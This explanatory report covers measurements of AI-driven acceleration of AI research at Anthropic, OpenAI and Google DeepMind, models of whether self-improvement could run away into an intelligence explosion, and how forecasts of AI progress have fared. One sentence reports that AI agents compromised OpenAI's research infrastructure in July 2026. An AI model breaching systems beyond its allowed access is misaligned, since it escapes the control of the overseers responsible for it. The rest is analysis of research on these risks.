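METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

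The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
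| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means the models improved almost as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The overall judgement also draws on the interviews and unpublished evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing assumptions such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Under the ECI's formula, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark counts for twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Anthropic's models are now close to the top of many benchmarks, so the estimate depends heavily on how much the last few percentage points count. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

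METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then. Or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Data on unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which allowed METR to include models the company never sold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with little change in pace before or after. The internal models continue the steeper trend. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

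### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). That multiplier would be about 1.2 if the total speed-up is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3.

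The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and stressed that the 80% was a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

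So far, AI mostly makes human researchers faster. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested instead that Anthropic may simply have started to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025.

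This theory fits the public scores and METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But a new training method would explain the start of the acceleration better than its continuation. METR's claim about AI concerns October 2026, a year after the break. METR also had access to reinforcement learning data that outsiders have not seen. If the pace increases again without a comparable change in method, nostalgebraist's explanation will become less likely.

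### What Anthropic kept private

Readers can't check METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a table of the important evidence that the team could and could not discuss. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements taken during training, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say where it had relied on removed evidence, and it wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

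METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety work and making models more capable.

The assessment showed that Anthropic's public and private estimates had differed in emphasis. The public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

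The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might meet the threshold very soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

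### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, measures how the company's own researchers use AI. It covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some were using as much as $23,000 a day by November.

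OpenAI's research organisation also used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each eight-hour day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. These figures measure how long agents ran, not how much useful work they did. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours uses three agent-days, even if three of the agents produce nothing useful.

A more direct measure is the share of tasks that agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Longer tasks needed more supervision. In the September data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

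The agents' abilities were also uneven. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding of inference systems, the software that runs finished models. A researcher who delegates both jobs saves time on the first but may still have to do most of the second.

These success rates depend on how the outcomes were judged and which tasks researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI used an AI system to judge the outcomes in its September data and left out cases where the result was uncertain. The success rate will understate the models' improvement if researchers give agents harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

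OpenAI found that agents had clearly eased one bottleneck, getting researchers help with technical problems in their experiments. Several teams held office hours for this purpose, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people.

Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so agents alone don't explain the increase. More experiments don't necessarily mean more progress on capabilities, either. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, tests of new safety and security measures took up most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models for over two weeks.

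In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because work that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

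### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind published its findings on this question when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. It also issued a safety and security report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more organisational investment.

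AI may have sped up research even if the rate of progress stayed steady. Suppose new ideas had become harder to find, which alone would have slowed progress by 20%. If AI made research 1.25 times as fast, the two effects would cancel out, and the index would keep rising at its old rate. To separate them, Google would have to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI.

This may partly explain why the October findings differ from what Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said soon afterwards. According to The News International, he said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI could have contributed a lot to the latest models without raising the rate of progress above its trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work, or using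 the term more broadly. His remark is weaker evidence than the index because it came without a measurement.

### Why the companies' results might differ

AI may actually help some companies more than others. In the ten-day project, a tenfold gain in coding speed made the researcher 1.8 times as productive. If coding had taken only two of the ten days, the researcher would have been 1.2 times as productive. A company whose researchers mostly wait for training runs would benefit less from the same agents than one whose researchers mostly wait for code. Companies also use different models, and their staff may have adopted agents at different times.

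The size of a speedup also depends on the earlier pace used for comparison. METR noted that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, so comparing its current pace with its 2025 pace would show a smaller change, even if its models were now improving as fast as Anthropic's.

Some figures that seem to conflict measure different things. Google's 88% is the share of code changes in which a person was involved, however briefly, while OpenAI's 46% is the share of research tasks of a certain length that agents finished alone. Neither figure contradicts a doubling of progress at Anthropic, where people also remained involved in the most important work, because agents can make researchers much faster without replacing them.

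The companies also have reasons to make their progress look fast or slow, since a fast pace may impress investors but may also bring calls for regulation or trigger a company's own safety commitments. OpenAI and Google chose which of their internal results to publish. At Anthropic, METR controlled the conclusions but not how much of the evidence it could publish.

Finally, the capability indexes may be too imprecise to show a real difference between Anthropic and Google. The lowest estimate in METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's scores is 1.1 times the earlier rate, and Google might well have described that as no significant speed-up.

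## When do the loops add up to accelerating progress?

AI progress would speed up by itself if each gain in capability brought enough extra research to produce an even larger gain. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the research loop was a little over half as strong as this requires. Later reports from Anthropic's staff would put it close to the threshold, but the inputs are so uncertain that the true strength could be well below or above it. Researchers also disagree about whether AI labour can keep speeding up research if computing power for experiments stays fixed.

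### Jones's model of ideas

Cunningham and colleagues start with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to algorithms, and leaving out a constant, it is:

yearly improvement = L^λ × A^d

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent d is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. It is positive if earlier discoveries mainly help researchers make new ones, and negative if they mainly use up the easy ideas.

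Suppose d is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same. When efficiency doubles, the absolute improvement each year rises by 32%, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. That improvement is now added to a base twice as large, so the percentage growth rate falls by about a third. With λ = 1, the company would need 52% more researchers to keep efficiency growing at its old percentage rate.

With a fixed staff, growth speeds up only if d is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of d well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They also cite studies of software and AI algorithms that found d too low for growth to speed up. In these fields, steady progress has required more and more research.

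### Adding AI to the research staff

AI adds a second loop, since better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find better algorithms. Let c be the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, and r the percentage increase in new improvements from 1% more capability. With staff and compute fixed, progress speeds up if:

d + r × c > 1

The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add up the loops and compare the total with one. In this example, d is 0.4, c is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

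| r | AI loop (r × c) | Total | Months for each of the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth fades |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth is steady |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Growth accelerates |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before. In the last row, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. This can't happen, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

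Efficiency keeps improving even in the first row, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In practice, companies also add staff and compute, so progress can stay fast or speed up for a while even if the condition isn't met.

### Adding money and data

A more capable model can also earn money for compute and bring in data. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops by assuming that 1% more revenue leads a company to add 1% more compute and data each year. Progress then accelerates if three terms add up to more than one:

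r × c/(1 − d) + y × (t + q) + c × y × x/(1 − d) > 1

Here y is the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, t is the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute, and q is the elasticity of capability with respect to data. Finally, x is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the compute that researchers use for experiments and AI agents.

Suppose d = 0.4, c = 0.5, r = 0.6, y = 0.5, t = 0.5, q = 0.1 and x = 0.6. The research loop contributes 0.5, extra training compute and data contribute 0.3, and extra research compute contributes 0.25. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates, even though no single term is large enough to cause this alone. If rising chip prices halved what extra revenue could buy, the total would fall to 0.78 and growth would fade.

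The formula ignores delays, such as the time it takes to build a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues leave money and data out of their calibration, partly because these loops are slower and partly for simplicity.

### How strong is the research loop?

To calibrate the research loop, the researchers rewrite the condition as a product:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

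The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the ECI and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency, or about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles.

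The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point. At that rate, one extra point brings 15% more research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by 15% and adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the threshold would be met if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

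By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold speed-up. If the company's models had improved at the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, they would have been about 23 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet by then, and about seven points above their spring level.

| Period | Reported speed-up | ECI points gained | Research gain per point | Share of required strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
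| February 2025 to spring 2026 | 1 to 4 | 16 | 9% | 0.56 |
| February 2025 to October 2026 | 1 to 12 | 23 | 11% | 0.70 |
| Spring to October 2026 | 4 to 12 | 7 | 16% | 1.02 |

The gains per point, like the threshold, are on a logarithmic scale. Taken at face value, the last row would mean the loop had just become strong enough to sustain itself.

The last row is weak evidence. The October figure comes from informal polls and the spring figure from a different survey, so some of the increase from 4 to 12 may reflect the change in method. Anthropic's models were also improving faster than the frontier had been. If they gained 10 points after spring instead of 7, the gain per point would be 11%.

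Labour is also only part of research effort. With Kwa's rough exponent of 0.55, tripling what researchers get done increases research effort only 1.8-fold. This reduces the 16% in the last row to 9%.

The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls to 7%. If efficiency grows threefold but research effort grows fivefold, it rises to 23%. Research effort may well be growing faster than the calibration assumes, since OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Depending on which of these figures are right, the loop since spring could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 times as strong as required.

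A loop below the threshold can still increase growth a lot. In this model, a loop whose strength G stays constant and below one multiplies the long-run growth caused by outside inputs by 1/(1 − G), which is about 2.3 when G is 0.56 and 10 when G is 0.9. A forecaster who left out the loop could therefore badly underestimate growth even without self-sustaining acceleration.

### If AI could do all the research

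Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI helps human researchers today. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the research on AI software. Doubling the software's efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers the same chips could run.

The essay explains the result with an invented example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Two AI researchers then work on the second doubling, and four on the third:

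| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Growth fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Growth is steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Growth accelerates |

Progress becomes harder in every row. It still accelerates in the last row because the number of AI researchers doubles while the work they have to do grows by only 50%.

The returns to software research are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates when returns are above one. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing programs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle.

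These figures mostly cover efficiency, so the essay raises its best guess for returns to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and later stages of training. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute and AIs doing the research would not. Both adjustments are largely judgement. With returns of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and with returns of 2, it would take about 29% less time.

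*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work AI can do with a given amount of compute. It does not assume that AI can do every task. In this model, progress accelerates by itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 9,000. If AI can do every task but its efficiency stops improving, the company can do at most ten times as much research as its people could alone. If AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half the tasks, the other half limits the gain to about sixfold, under Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can make up for another.

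Tadepalli estimates capability from the growth of time horizons and takes the growth of efficiency from earlier studies:

| | Returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above one, but the estimate for efficiency is only slightly above. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, progress accelerated by itself in 49% of the simulations. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none accelerated, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

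The true chance of acceleration with fixed hardware is probably lower than 49%, because the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training and experiments.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before led Cotra to ask how much faster the company's researchers must be working. The answer takes three steps:

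1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally and the compute doesn't speed up, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold.
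3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that this brings the total to about tenfold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved a tenfold speed-up no matter how many people it hired, because a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. The estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported, though both figures are very rough.

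Cotra argues that this could compound, because better models should speed up researchers more, which would bring further improvements sooner. According to the article's subtitle, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

Cotra's steps also show how much extra labour this would take. If algorithms and compute contributed equally to past progress, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times as much labour. Quadrupling the pace requires algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. To double the pace a second time, the speed-up from AI would therefore have to grow more than fivefold. That isn't impossible, since the staff's reported speed-up tripled in about six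 months, but one doubling of the pace doesn't show that the next will be as easy.

### Can more labour make up for a lack of compute?

Cotra's second step depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully, millions of AI researchers could make fast progress on a fixed supply of chips. If every idea needs a large experiment, most of those researchers would have to wait for chips.

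Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much compute the companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large response suggests that one can easily replace the other. The result depended on how they defined compute:

| Research input besides labour | Elasticity of substitution | Interpretation |
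|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace compute |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10, statistically no different from 0 | Research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions |

The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size still cost more each year.

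In Whitfill and Wu's model, better software alone can cause runaway growth only if labour and compute are good substitutes for each other or d in Jones's equation exceeds 1. If d exceeded 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two reports may define training differently,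 but they show how little outsiders know about research compute.

Forethought gives several reasons why progress might continue even if compute is fixed. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers can also learn from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plenty of AI labour, a company could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it once the answer was clear and study the results more thoroughly.

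These replies work best for research that doesn't need tests near the size of the best models. If one full-sized training run uses all of a company's chips, better algorithms make the resulting model more capable but don't free chips for a second run of that size. Many past improvements worked only at large scale, so a company with fixed compute might find fewer such improvements.

Training also takes time, so progress couldn't become arbitrarily fast if each generation of AI researchers had to wait months for the next model. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain would let them train a model three times as fast with ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then mostly delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, provided each training run could be shorter than the last and still produce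 a better model.

### Temporary spurts

Progress can also meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, if AI helps with only some parts of training. Suppose that training has two parts, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only the first:

| Efficiency of the part AI can improve | Its share of remaining compute | Overall gain from improving it by another 1% |
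|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.5% |
| 3 times the original | 25% | 0.25% |
| 9 times the original | 10% | 0.1% |

The loop runs through this part of training, so it weakens as the overall gain shrinks. By the last row, it has a fifth of its original strength, and rapid progress can continue only if AI starts improving the other part.

METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun shows how AI agents can run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour kept producing gains. The published curve comes from a single agent run on one small problem, so more capable agents, or teams of agents working harder, might do better.

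An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. The research loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly.

### Friction and rising costs

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. AI agents can already work on a single measure, such as a model's loss. But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert also thinks that adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more repetition and waste.

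Lambert relies partly on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that further progress becomes harder as researchers learn more about intelligence. This is a reason to expect friction, but Lambert doesn't measure how much. In terms of the condition, friction would have to lower the elasticities faster than better models raised them.

Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics that AI is especially good at. In both, a model can check its answers, practise thousands of times and combine ideas from related fields. The comparison is strongest for small, well-defined problems. Testing a new way to train a leading model might require a large training run, which checking a mathematical proof does not.

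Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation, which uses the fourfold speed-up that staff reported, requires it to be only 1.8 times stronger. With their other inputs unchanged, Naam's range would correspond to a speed-up of about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the same 16 points. The disagreement could therefore come largely from how much one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

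Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November report on Anthropic weakens that argument for one company, though a doubling of the pace is not yet runaway acceleration.

Smith reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. They concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. But rising costs don't rule one out. In Forethought's example of accelerating progress, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the amount needed.

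### Bottlenecks in other sciences

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that progress across science could become much faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. If AI came to match human researchers, it could therefore quickly multiply total research effort. The paper predicts larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

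Scientists already report this kind of difference. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of this time back into research. Saving nearly seven hours in a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about 1.2 times as much work.

In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), nearly half of respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made it easier to produce ideas and analyse data, so experiments and checking results now caused more of the delay. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* likewise reports that AI was helping less in the laboratory. A longer list of ideas can still be useful if scientists choose better ones to test, but it doesn't let them run more tests.

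Checking also takes time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Even so, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who choose to join such a plan are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

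AI research has an advantage over laboratory science because agents can run most experiments on computers, without waiting for cells to grow or materials to arrive. But the experiments need the same chips that companies use to train models and serve paying customers. As agents produce more ideas, a company may need to use more of its compute to test them, even if that means training a smaller model or serving fewer users.

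## Have forecasts of AI progress been too slow?

Most forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and revenue in recent years have been too slow. Some were too fast, including parts of AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025. The tasks that agents reliably complete at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark trends would suggest. AI-assisted research explains little of the underestimates before late 2025, because AI did not yet speed up research much, but it may explain more of those since then.

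### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so the review also grades Todd's own forecasts.

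| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
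| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most, so the typical forecaster was even further off. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score for 16 months ahead, and models passed it in about four months.

Not all of Todd's forecasts were too slow. Todd's median forecast for the frontier companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion a year, which now looks too high. OpenAI's annual revenue rate in late November and Anthropic's in the third quarter add up to about $118 billion. Like most forecasters, Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

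The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026.

The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. Success within the first year or so was therefore surprising, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

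Todd describes company leaders as "a little" too optimistic and suggests that whatever they say will happen in six months will take six to 18. "A little" understates the slow end of that range, where progress takes three times as long as promised. By its own assessment, OpenAI did meet one target on time. It announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and said that month that it had one.

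### A group that got the benchmarks right

"Almost everyone" leaves out one group of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Most of them found the survey through an AI newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

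| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

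The FrontierMath result matches Todd's figure. It also shows that a good forecast was possible at the time, because these people predicted a score for 2025 that most LEAP members, asked months later, did not expect even by the end of 2026.

Their revenue forecast was too low partly because the organisers had given them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure. The same growth from the true figure would have given $21.8 billion, so the old figure accounts for about half of the miss on a logarithmic scale. The other half came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year instead of 3.4-fold.

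### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters had made similar mistakes before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
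|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasting errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

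General forecasting skill did not help much. Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasts but did not beat that rule either.

### Is computing an exception?

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

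In the 1989 book *Megamistakes*, Steven Schnaars argued that most forecasts for new technology had been far too optimistic. Even successful products such as microwave ovens and video recorders took more than twenty years to reach a mass market. Computing was the exception, and even boastful predictions about it had often come true. Schnaars attributed this to decades of steady change in one direction, as costs fell, performance rose and markets grew.

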